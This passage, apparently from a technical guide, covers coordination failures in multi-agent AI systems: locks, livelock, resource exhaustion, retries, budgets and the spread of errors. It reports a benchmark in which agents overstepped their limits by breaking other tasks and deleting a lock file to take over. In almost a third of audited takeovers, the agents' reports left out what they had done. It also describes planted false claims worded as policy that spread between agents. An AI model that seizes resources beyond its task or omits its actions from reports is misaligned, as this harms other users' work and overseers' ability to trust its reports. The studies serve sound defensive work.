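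Relying on lease expiry alone to free resources can disrupt healthy agents. In *LeaseGuard*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a program that records which agent holds each resource and checks that agent's health before another may interfere. When a healthy agent missed a renewal, its lease expired and the program let another agent disrupt its work. They recommend making renewal reliable or checking the holder's health before transferring a resource.

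The old holder can also cause damage if it hasn't detected that its lock has expired and writes to a database that another agent has since locked. The program can number each lock it grants, and the database can reject writes that carry an old number. This doesn't undo actions already taken outside the database, though. If an agent has sent 40 of 100 refunds when its lock expires, and the next agent starts from the beginning, 40 customers get their money twice. Each refund therefore needs its own identifier so that the payment service can reject duplicates.

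Forced release takes a resource from its holder. In the web shop, suppose the coder has three hours of unsaved edits, the tester has been running tests for ten minutes, and the database agent has converted half the customer records. Stopping the tester loses only ten minutes of work and frees the machine for the coder. When the coder finishes, the database agent can have the code, and the tester can start again afterwards. A program that chooses which agent to stop needs data on how much work each would lose and whether it has done anything irreversible. Saving work regularly reduces the loss, whichever agent is stopped.

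An agent that wants a resource should not decide whether to take it from the task holding it. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that required a resource held by another running task, along with enough privileges to stop that task. Across 17 models, agents completed their own task and broke the other one in 44.5% of runs. When the holder had a lock or lease, this rose to 54.5%. One agent found that another process was using Git's lock file, deleted the file and took over. An instruction to avoid affecting existing work reduced the overall rate only to 38.2%.

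Xie and colleagues also found that in 31.9% of the deliberate takeovers they audited, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. Every case in the test contained a conflict, so these rates don't show how often takeovers happen in practice.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, LeaseGuard, a check outside the model, worked much better than instructions alone. In 60 staged conflicts, two models that had only an instruction to preserve existing work made unauthorised takeovers in 73.3% of runs. LeaseGuard reduced this to zero, and the share of runs in which both tasks survived and the new one succeeded rose from 21.7% to 91.7%. An ordinary lock that admitted one request at a time did no better than no protection, because it didn't record who was entitled to the resource. The models were very small and chose from a fixed list of actions. An agent with unrestricted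 command-line access could bypass LeaseGuard.

### Livelock and stalled planning

In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress. This happens to the dining philosophers if they all pick up their right forks, find the left ones taken, put their forks down, wait a minute, and keep repeating this in step. Two coding agents can do the same if they discover a conflict, both withdraw their changes, and then both resubmit them. Endless exchanges of messages are another form of livelock.

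A planner can also stall even when the agents it directs answer correctly. In *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir had a language model direct three agents in a logic puzzle about four houses. Each agent knew only one type of clue. When the agents were conventional logic programs, the planner kept asking similar questions whose answers added nothing. The run was cut off after 31 rounds, only 5 of which had made progress. When the agents were language models, the team solved the puzzle, but some of the agents' deductions didn't follow from their clues. The study used one puzzle and mostly single runs, so it doesn't show how common such stalls are.

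Traces can help distinguish these problems:

| Problem | What the agents do | What happens to shared state |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Each agent in a loop waits for the next | It stays the same |
| Abandoned lock | Agents wait for one that has crashed or moved on | It stays the same |
| Livelock | Several agents repeat the same actions and reactions | It changes but keeps returning to earlier values |
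| Stalled planning | A planner keeps asking and other agents keep answering | It changes little or not at all |

Token use alone is an unreliable sign of deadlock, because a deadlocked agent may use many tokens if it keeps checking whether a lock is free or announcing that it is standing by.

A progress check looks for results instead of activity. After each round, Osama and colleagues' program computed a fingerprint of the shared notes, a short code that changes whenever the notes do. It counted consecutive rounds with neither a new fingerprint nor a newly settled fact. When the count reached a low threshold, the program called the planner for a new plan, and at a higher threshold it stopped the run.

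This check would miss a livelock in which two agents keep changing a value back and forth, because the fingerprint changes every round. Comparing each fingerprint with all earlier ones would reveal the repetition. The fingerprint must leave out timestamps and message counts, which change even when the work doesn't. The limit must allow for the slowest legitimate step. A long test run may change nothing for an hour, so it should report intermediate results.

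Random delays break a livelock because the agents stop retrying at the same time. If two agents each pick one of ten retry times at random, they collide 10% of the time, and they collide three times in a row only once in 1,000. The range of possible delays must be longer than the action takes. If submitting and testing a change takes five minutes, a random delay of up to one second will hardly help. An ordinary program should pick the delays, rather than the agents themselves, because copies of a model might pick the same "random" number.

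Random delays don't resolve a deadlock unless the agents release what they hold before waiting, and such delays don't help a planner that keeps asking the wrong questions. Delays also slow the agents down. Gemini agents acting as dining philosophers avoided deadlock when told to wait occasionally, but they ate less than half as much as those given a rule for which fork to take first.

### Cursor's experience with locks

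In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin described an early system at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, in which agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Agents kept the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents worked at the pace of two or three. Some crashed while holding the lock, tried to acquire it when they already held it, or changed the file without it.

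A single lock can cause such a slowdown. If each agent holds the lock for a share f of its working time, the team can work at most 1/f times as fast as one agent. A limit of two to three times would mean that agents held the lock for a third to a half of their working time. Once the team reaches that limit, adding agents only lengthens the queue for the lock.

Lin doesn't report how often each problem occurred, or describe a loop in which different agents waited for each other. If an agent forgets to release a lock, no loop forms, so a program that searches the wait-for graph for loops would miss the problem. An expiry time on the lock would eventually release it. An agent that waits for a lock it already holds forms a loop containing only itself.

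Cursor then replaced the locks with a check that rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress. Counting code changes would not have revealed this, so it is better to measure progress towards the goal, for example by counting the required features that pass their tests.

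In the system Cursor adopted next, planners create tasks and each worker completes one without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue. Lin reports that hundreds of workers could then work on the same code with few conflicts. Cursor also removed an "integrator" that checked quality and resolved conflicts, because it had become a bottleneck and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and Lin considers the wording of the agents' instructions more important than the models or the harness. But with the new division of work, workers no longer had to lock a shared file to decide who did what, which removed a major reason for waiting.

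## Preventing agents from exhausting shared resources

Agents that never wait for each other's locks can still use up a resource they all need. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a team of agents sharing a fixed pool of credits that is refilled once a day and spent on a paid service. Each agent's use may be reasonable for its own task, but together the agents can empty the pool before the next refill.

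| What runs out | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| Memory | The operating system stops programs, including some that weren't at fault |
| Disk space | Builds and saves fail |
| Processor time | Tests time out that pass when run alone |
| Request capacity | "Too many requests" errors, and more requests for each accepted job |
| Tokens | Token use rises but the number of finished tasks doesn't |
| Money | Spending per finished task exceeds the plan |
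| Reviewers' attention | Finished work waits longer and longer for approval |

A backlog can have other causes, though. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, hundreds of proposed changes stayed unmerged largely because they conflicted.

A busy agent may be wasting tokens. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that ran around the clock with their own e-mail accounts. One agent, told to check its e-mail and respond when appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers eventually limited it to unread messages.

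### Flooding a job queue

The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one job for every 20,500 requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so the experiment doesn't show how much capacity the polling wasted.

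Exhausting a shared resource is a commons problem, in which each user gains by taking more but the resulting shortage affects everyone. Suppose ten agents poll equally often for a free place, which goes to the next request to arrive, so each agent has a 10% chance of getting it. An agent that doubles its polling rate raises its chance to 2/11, or about 18%. But if all ten double their rates, each is back at 10% and the system must answer twice as many requests. If one agent alone halves its rate, it only lowers its own chance, to about 5%.

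*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes this kind of joint over-demand from monopolisation, in which a few agents take most of a resource. Limiting the greediest agent helps against monopolisation but does little when every agent asks for slightly too much.

Copies of one model make the problem worse because they tend to react alike, whereas some people in a queue would give up, come back later or complain to the operator. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same branch name, Anthropic describes several agents that independently titled their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated game that rewards cooperation, Anthropic's agents all betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score. Copies can also share mistakes of judgement, so they may miss errors when they check each other's work.

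### What crowding costs

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) measured this effect with two simulated servers. In one test, 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna each had one job. Server A could take six jobs per round and server B could take two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A. The ten that A rejected moved to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the request counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the groups finished sooner.

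In another test, nine jobs remained with one round left, and the agents had just learned that server A was working again after a failure. The group could finish eight jobs by using both servers, but four of the five models sent nearly every request to A and finished about six. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished 4.9 on average. If each agent had independently chosen A with 74% probability, the average would have been 7.4.

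The researchers then added a number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for.

| Average jobs finished, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

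Different numbers helped Sol because it tended to choose B when its number was high, so some agents went to each server. Luna and Haiku mostly ignored the numbers.

Crowding one server does no harm when that server has spare capacity. With only six jobs left, or with one more round, Haiku's agents still all chose server A but finished as many jobs as they could have using both servers. A team may therefore crowd one server for months without harm, until the load rises.

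Random numbers also failed to help in *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), where eleven agents repeatedly chose between two sides and those on the less crowded side won. A single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent had a small, uncertain advantage over ten agents using a weaker model. But when six agents used Pro, they did worse than the other five. Giving each agent a private random number didn't restore the advantage, because few agents based their choices on it. An ordinary program that assigns jobs to servers is more reliable, and would finish all eight jobs in Ezaki and colleagues' test.

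### A machine for each agent

The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in November 2026 took 28.7 hours and used roughly 2 billion output tokens, or about 2 million per agent. Martin and colleagues started them with a list of milestones and 47 results already proved in the September project.

The researchers reached the limit of a single shared machine at about 100 agents. They had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processor time ran out.

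Average memory use is a poor guide to how many agents a machine can run. Suppose a machine has 256 GB of memory and each of 100 agents normally uses 2 GB, for a total of 200 GB. If checking a proof briefly raises an agent's use to 8 GB, ten agents that start a check at the same moment bring the total to 260 GB, which is more than the machine has.

Martin and colleagues solved this by giving each agent its own small virtual machine. The agents shared their work through Git and a PostgreSQL database. The database supports transactions, which let an agent check that a task is free and claim it in one step, even when many others are writing at the same time.

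Separate machines need more memory in total, since each must have room for its own peak. In the example, 100 machines with 8 GB each have 800 GB between them. Even on separate machines, all 1,000 agents shared the same database, code repository and connection to the model, so these needed enough capacity for the whole team.

### Retries that multiply

Retrying a failed request is sensible when failures are rare, but retries multiply when several layers of software each make them. Suppose an orchestrator gives a subagent three attempts at a task, the subagent calls a tool up to three times per attempt, and the tool contacts a database up to three times per call. If the database is down, one task causes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database calls. With up to k attempts in each of n layers, the maximum is kⁿ.

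If each database call fails independently with the same probability, the average number of calls per task is as follows:

| Share of database calls that fail | Average calls per task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 27 |

The extra load is therefore small in ordinary tests and greatest when the database is least able to handle it. If only the tool retries, the maximum is three calls.

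Such layers are common in ordinary software. An article in ACM Queue gives the example of Hadoop's file system, which depends on a coordination service that depends on the internet's naming system. Each has its own timeouts and retries. Language-model agents can add another layer, because an agent that sees an error may decide to try again after the software has stopped retrying.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

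Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original problem has gone. Bronson and colleagues called this a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021).

Suppose a service answers 100 requests a second in the order they arrive, and agents send 80 new ones a second. An agent that gets no answer within ten seconds sends its request again, up to three times in total. The agent doesn't notify the service that it has stopped waiting for the first copy, so the service answers that one too.

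Now the service stops for 15 seconds. When it resumes, 1,600 requests are waiting, 400 of which are repeats. A request at the back of the queue must wait 16 seconds, so its sender gives up and sends another copy. Soon the agents are sending 240 requests a second. The queue keeps growing, and the service spends all its time on answers that arrive too late.

The same 80 new requests a second can therefore leave the service healthy or keep it broken. Without other changes, the service recovers only if new requests fall below 33 a second, because three copies of each must fit within its capacity of 100. Turning off retries also works, since the service can then clear 20 waiting requests a second.

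*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) found such failures in public incident reports from organisations large and small. Brooker (2021) pointed out that specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew the problem well. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulation to predict when a service is vulnerable to these failures.

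Anthropic's job queue differs because the agents flooded it without any initial breakdown. But agents could easily make a metastable failure worse, because an agent that gives up on a request may restart its whole task, which adds new requests to the repeated ones.

### Subagents that start subagents

Suppose an agent splits its task among five subagents, each of them does the same, and so on. With b subagents per agent and d levels below the first agent, the total number of agents is

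1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

An agent that uses a million tokens at an average price of $10 per million costs $10, about the average cost of a session in Carlini's C compiler project.

| Levels below the first agent | Agents | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 million | $60 |
| 2 | 31 | 31 million | $310 |
| 3 | 156 | 156 million | $1,560 |
| 4 | 781 | 781 million | $7,810 |

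If each agent starts five others, four levels of delegation bring the total to 781 agents, including the first, and the lowest level accounts for 80% of the cost. If each agent takes two minutes to delegate, all 781 exist after eight minutes, long before anyone sees a daily bill. This can happen even when every agent behaves normally, because each starts only a few others and may have no information about how many already exist.

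### Whether more capable agents share better

Researchers often study how agents share a resource that grows back. In a common version of GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave each month doubles, up to 100 tons, so they can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they take 12 each, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the lake is empty in the third. Most groups in the original study failed to preserve the resource.

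Some newer models do better when all agents have equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model drew from a shared pool of $120 that worked like the lake. Groups using GPT-5, o3 or GPT-4o preserved the pool in all five runs, while groups using o4-mini did so in two. However, the game also paid agents for what they left in the pool, which made restraint easier.

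Borah then let one agent choose last and take as much as it liked. GPT-5 groups emptied the pool in every run, while groups of the older GPT-4o still preserved it every time. When the last agent could take at most $30 per round, GPT-5 groups again preserved the pool in all five runs.

Scarcity also makes sharing harder. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model drew on a shared energy reserve and had to keep their own power on without communicating. Copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand didn't exceed the rate at which it could refill. When demand exceeded that rate by 10% or 20%, all three drained the reserve, although they could have reduced their demand. The researchers calculated that even selfish agents would have preserved it if they had given enough weight to their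 own future supply.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes another fishing experiment, in which groups of five agents could pass binding laws but didn't have enough fish for everyone. With extended reasoning, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. Every successful group succeeded by expelling members.

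According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested three or four agents that repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one or two. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents choosing at random, with a probability matched to the capacity, would have overloaded it in 26% to 31%. The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak because other settings also varied.

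Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, compared groups of varied agents that learned from experience with agents that chose at random. The learning groups overloaded a shared resource less when it had room for more than about half the agents, and more when it had room for fewer. The experiment used GPT-2 and other very small models, so the exact threshold may not apply to current models.

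The results conflict partly because the experiments test different skills. In the lake experiment, the right choice for every agent is to take 10 tons, and better reasoning can help each agent find that number. When there is room for only some agents, it is always wrong for all of them to make the same choice, and a better argument for one option may lead even more agents to choose it.

Agents can also manage a shared resource worse in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies as programs and simulated users who copied whichever settings earned most. On a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four reached 91%, while groups of 64, where selfish instructions had spread, reached 15%. A company that runs all the agents can prevent that spread by choosing their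 instructions itself. When all the strategies followed instructions to serve the group, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every group size, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached only 50% in groups of 64.

### Remedies and their costs

An admission limit makes a service reject work that it can't finish in time. In the overload example, a limit of 500 waiting requests would let the service answer everything it accepted within about five seconds, before the agents gave up. The limit can also prevent a failed machine's work from overloading the others. Its drawback is that the service turns some requests away. Fixed shares for each agent also have a drawback, since they can waste capacity. If ten agents may each use a tenth of a service and only two are active, 80% of it goes unused.

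Waiting agents send fewer requests if they retry after random delays that grow with each failure. A program might wait a random time of up to one second after the first failure, then up to two, four and eight seconds, with a maximum of one minute. It would soon send about 120 requests an hour, instead of the 108,000 it would send by polling 30 times a second. But it might notice a free place up to a minute late. An agent that ignores the rule would also get most of the places, so the service should enforce its own limit too.

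A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service after repeated failures, then lets a test call through before resuming. In the overload example, a 20-second stop would give the service time to clear its 1,600 waiting requests, but the agents would produce another 1,600 in that time. If they sent these all at once, the overload would return, so the breaker must release them gradually. The breaker also blocks some calls that would have succeeded.

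Each subagent's budget should come out of its parent's remaining money. If the first agent has $100, it and all its descendants can then spend at most $100 in total. With a separate $10 limit for each agent, the 781 agents in the earlier example could spend $7,810 without any of them exceeding its limit. The drawback of sharing one budget is that a subagent may run out of money just before it finishes. An even split of $100 among 781 agents would leave each with about 13 cents.

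Caps on the number of subagents prevent this fragmentation. They must limit the depth of the tree or the total number of subagents, because a limit of five per agent allows the tree in the example to keep growing. Any cap will sometimes stop an agent from delegating work that would benefit from running in parallel.

Agents can also agree on rules among themselves. Anthropic suggests a shared forum for this, but expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. In Rehm's fishery, letting agents vote on binding laws raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75% when fish were plentiful, though this could be due to chance. Voting made almost no difference when fish were scarce. A reserve of 100 units helped more in the harshest version, raising success from 2.5% to 27.5%, usually without expelling anyone.

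Agreed rules need to cover every agent. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1 and told those below 0.22 to use server B. When the others could choose freely, Haiku's groups finished 7.33 jobs instead of 6, but Luna's finished 5.25 instead of 6.25 because too many of the others also chose B. When the rule sent all the others to server A, Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and finished 7.46 jobs.

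### A worked budget

Suppose a team has $500 to fix 60 bugs in a web shop, and one person reviews the fixes. In a trial on ten older bugs, agents needed 12 attempts. An attempt took 30 minutes and cost $5 on average. Each agent made about ten model requests a minute and used up to 6 GB of memory.

At this rate, 60 fixes will take 72 attempts and cost $360. The orchestrator needs another $40, which leaves a reserve of $100.

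The team next works out how many agents each resource can support. The model provider allows 100 requests a minute, and the team reserves 20 of them for the orchestrator and for retries. The reviewer can check six fixes an hour. An agent makes two attempts an hour and five in six succeed, so it produces 1.67 fixes an hour.

| Resource | Available | Needed per agent | Agents supported |
|---|---|---|---|
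| Memory | 120 GB | 6 GB | 20 |
| Model requests | 80 per minute | 10 per minute | 8 |
| Review | 6 fixes per hour | 1.67 fixes per hour | 3.6 |

The team uses four agents. The reviewer needs ten hours however many agents there are, and four agents finish their work in nine, so the review queue stays short. Eight would finish in four and a half hours, but 33 fixes would then be waiting for review, and some would be outdated by the time the reviewer reached them.

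An ordinary program controls spending. It starts an attempt only if $8 is free after subtracting the orchestrator's share and the money set aside for other attempts, and it then sets aside that $8 for the new attempt. Before each model request, it checks that the agent has enough money left to cover the request's highest possible cost. It takes back whatever the agent doesn't spend. Total spending therefore can't exceed $500.

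Each agent may start two subagents, which share its $8 budget and can't start any of their own. If all four agents did this at once, 12 would be running and would need 120 requests a minute, more than the provider allows, so the program also limits the total to eight running at a time. Only this program retries failed model requests, with growing random delays and at most three attempts. After ten failures in a row across the team, it stops all requests for a minute.

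After 20 fixes, the team has spent $180, or $9 per fix instead of the planned $6.67. At that rate, the $320 left will pay for only 35 of the remaining 40 fixes. The program pauses new attempts and alerts the person in charge, who finds that the agents run every test after each small edit. When they run only the relevant tests until a fix is nearly ready, the cost falls to $7 per fix. The last 40 fixes cost $280, bringing the total to $460. Without this saving, the team would have had to leave five bugs unfixed, so it makes sense to fix the most important bugs first.

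## Estimating how far one agent's error will spread

A team of agents can stay within its budget and still spend most of it on work based on one agent's mistake. How far the mistake spreads depends on how readily agents accept it, how often they later abandon it, and who reads whose work. Formulas based on these factors are useful for comparing designs but less reliable for predicting how many agents will end up wrong.

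### Ten steps that are each 95% reliable

Suppose a job has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. If failures are independent and nobody repairs them, all ten steps succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

This calculation leaves out the possibility that later steps correct earlier errors. If a step that receives a wrong result corrects it half the time, the final result is right 91% of the time, or 81% if steps correct only one wrong result in five.

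It also leaves out errors that cause more errors. Suppose each of ten steps is 95% reliable when its input is right but always fails when its input is wrong. The chance of a flawless run is still 60%, but the average run now contains 2.4 wrong steps, compared with 0.5 if errors were independent.

It therefore matters how the 95% per-step success rate was measured. If it is an average over real runs, it includes steps that failed because an earlier step failed. Failures then cluster in a few bad runs, so more than 60% of runs have no failures. In the extreme case, where all ten steps succeed or fail together, 95% of runs have no failures.

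### The model in *From Spark to Fire*

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe a false claim as something that agents catch from each other. Their model uses four quantities:

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim in round t, meaning that it states the claim as true or relies on it.
- β is the chance, per round, that one neighbour holding the claim gets an agent to adopt it.
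- δ is the chance, per round, that an agent holding the claim drops it.
- A is a table of ones and zeros that describes the network. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output, and 0 otherwise.

The probabilities for the next round are

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that doesn't hold it yet. The product is the chance that every neighbour fails to pass the claim on, so the square brackets contain the chance that at least one succeeds. The average of sᵢ(t) over all agents is the coverage, the expected share of the team that holds the claim.

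For a mesh of five agents, in which every agent reads every other, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Suppose one agent starts with a false claim. After one round, it still holds the claim with probability 1 − δ = 0.975, and each of the other four has adopted it with probability β = 0.37. The expected coverage is therefore (0.975 + 4 × 0.37)/5, or 49%. The same equation gives 78% after two rounds and 92% after three.

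When fitting the model, Xie and colleagues instead gave every agent the same initial chance of holding the claim. If that chance is 20% for each of the five agents, coverage after one round is only 41%, because some attempts to spread the claim reach agents that already hold it.

### The growth condition

While few agents hold the claim, it is rare for two neighbours to pass it to the same agent at once. The equation then simplifies to

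s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

where I stands for each agent's influence on its own next state. Over many rounds, this multiplies the coverage by about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round. The claim therefore spreads if

βρ(A) > δ

The spectral radius ρ(A) is the long-run factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step. In a mesh of five agents, each agent has four readers, so the number of routes quadruples with each step and ρ(A) is 4. In a star, a hub exchanges messages with four workers that don't read each other. One route from the hub becomes four, but each of those leads only back to the hub, so the number quadruples every two steps and ρ(A) is 2. In a one-way chain, no route continues past the last agent, so ρ(A) is 0.

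| Five agents | ρ(A) | βρ(A) if β = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 |
| Chain with one backward link | 1 | 0.37 |
| Star | 2 | 0.74 |
| Mesh | 4 | 1.48 |

In the mesh, βρ(A) is about 59 times δ. Since δ can't be more than 1, the claim would spread at first even if every agent dropped it after one round. Fewer or less trusting readers would help this team more than having agents reconsider their own earlier statements.

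### Experiments on six frameworks

Xie and colleagues planted an error in teams of three or four agents built with six widely used frameworks. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the standing instructions of the agent that started the work and counted how many agents then used it.

| Framework | Arrangement | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89% |
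| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
| CrewAI, LangGraph | Star | 100% |
| AutoGen, CAMEL | Mesh | 100% |

The arrangement of the agents mainly affected how fast the notice spread. It moved along chains one agent at a time, reached all workers once a hub had adopted it, and reached every agent in a mesh within three messages. Several teams had an agent that reviewed the work, but this didn't stop the spread.

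The starting point mattered much more in the two star systems. A notice that started at the hub reached every agent, while one that started at a worker had an infection rate of 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. If these rates are percentages of agents, they are lower than the 25% that one wrong worker in a team of four would produce alone, so the worker given the notice must often have ignored it or never had a turn.

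The model correctly predicts that errors spread most widely when they start at the hub, but it underestimates the difference. For a hub with three workers, the simplified equation predicts that an error at the hub spreads about 1.7 times as widely as one at a worker. The measured ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. This is probably because workers follow the hub more readily than the hub believes them, a difference the model can't represent because it uses the same β for all links.

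Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. When they intervened at the second, fourth and sixth steps, the teams had already produced 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of affected work, respectively. But waiting longer lets more affected work accumulate almost by definition, and the measure doesn't show whether the corrections succeeded.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives better evidence that late correction fails. In the pipelines it describes, each agent received only the previous agent's text, without the sources. Without any checks, 60.7% of false claims survived to the end, and a check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%. By then, earlier agents had rewritten the claims so heavily that the checker lacked the information it needed. The share of false claims that no later check could catch rose from 24.6% at the first hand-off to 89.3% at the last.

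### Why the condition fails for pipelines

Because ρ(A) is zero in a one-way chain, the growth condition predicts that no claim will spread there, however trusting the agents are. Yet the five-agent chain that Xie and colleagues used to fit their model reached 92% coverage. Hidden feedback can't explain this, because they built the chain with links only from each agent to the next. (They tested chains with some backward links separately.)

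The condition fails because it describes what happens over an unlimited number of rounds. Suppose each agent in the chain has a 90% chance per round of adopting the claim from the agent before it, and nobody drops it. After four rounds, the claim has spread to 3.6 more agents on average. Including the agent that started it, an average of 4.6 of the five agents, or 92%, hold the claim. If agents sometimes dropped the claim, it would eventually disappear because no loop could bring it back, but the pipeline delivers its result long before then.

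The full equation can handle a chain, since it follows the claim round by round. For a pipeline that runs once, it is even simpler to multiply the chances along the route. Xie and colleagues also fitted their model to runs in which they had worded false claims persuasively:

| Framework | Arrangement | β | δ | βρ(A), four agents | Final results containing the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 0.985 | 0.002 | 0 | 96% |
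| MetaGPT | Chain | 0.593 | 0.000 | 0 | 94% |
| CrewAI | Star | 0.220 | 0.020 | 0.38 | 42% |
| LangGraph | Star | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.81 | 99.7% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 0.363 | 0.002 | 1.09 | 98.6% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 0.270 | 0.010 | 0.81 | 99.7% |

For LangChain, three hand-offs give 0.985³, or 96%, which matches the result. For MetaGPT they give only 21%, but the observed figure is 94%. MetaGPT's agents read all the earlier documents, not just the latest, and adding those links raises the prediction to 84%. This is only a rough check, because β comes from a fit to the whole run, but it shows that A should record what agents actually read.

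The condition is also not very informative for systems with loops, because almost any loop satisfies it when δ is close to zero. CrewAI satisfies it by a wide margin, yet fewer than half of its final results contained the claim. In one LangGraph test, a protective layer that screened messages held coverage to 4%, even though βρ(A) was still above δ. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a rough guide for early analysis.

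The condition can show whether a network has loops that might keep an error circulating, and whether changing the links would weaken those loops. Running the full equation for the number of rounds the team will work is a better way to predict coverage.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, avoid the problem by treating each turn an agent takes as a separate point in the network. A loop that runs three times becomes a one-way sequence of three passes. They measure how strongly an error in each agent's input changes its output, put these strengths in a table W, and add up the effects along routes of every length:

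I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ

L is the number of links in the longest route. Because every route ends, the sum is finite without any condition on growth. In tests on six kinds of team, the predicted ranking of situations by how far errors spread had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the steps in between. The predictions were less accurate about the size of the spread. They were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26.

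### What the fitted values measure

To fit the values β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, Xie and colleagues planted a random code, similar to a product number, and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact code. The values therefore describe how often agents repeat a piece of text, not how they treat false claims. An agent could copy the code without believing anything, or rely on a false claim after rewording it.

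The procedure may also have made δ too small. Once every agent in a trial had repeated the code, the researchers counted all of them as infected for the remaining rounds, so the data could not show any agent dropping it later. The curves fit the data closely, but each fit adjusted two numbers to match only four points.

Wording has a large effect on how far a claim spreads. In a further experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims into ordinary messages. In 17 of 18 combinations of framework and task, plainly stated claims reached the final result in at most 12% of runs. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks.

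An agent's own mistake usually comes without such a label, so it may persuade other agents less than these planted errors did. But copies of one model tend to find the same mistakes plausible, so an agent's own mistake may also persuade them more than a plainly worded planted claim would. Experiments with planted errors can't show which effect is stronger.

Errors that arise naturally can travel far. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between an error and its first visible symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In one system, Magentic-One, 90% of the 29 runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents didn't use it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents stop an error in time.

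An agent can accept a wrong message even when it has the correct evidence. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studied single hand-offs and found that some agents cited the correct evidence in their reasoning, then adopted the sender's wrong conclusion.

### Chains that reduced errors

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about chains in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026). They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an improved answer. They split the answers into separate claims and scored each claim from 0 (well supported by known facts) to 1 (poorly supported).

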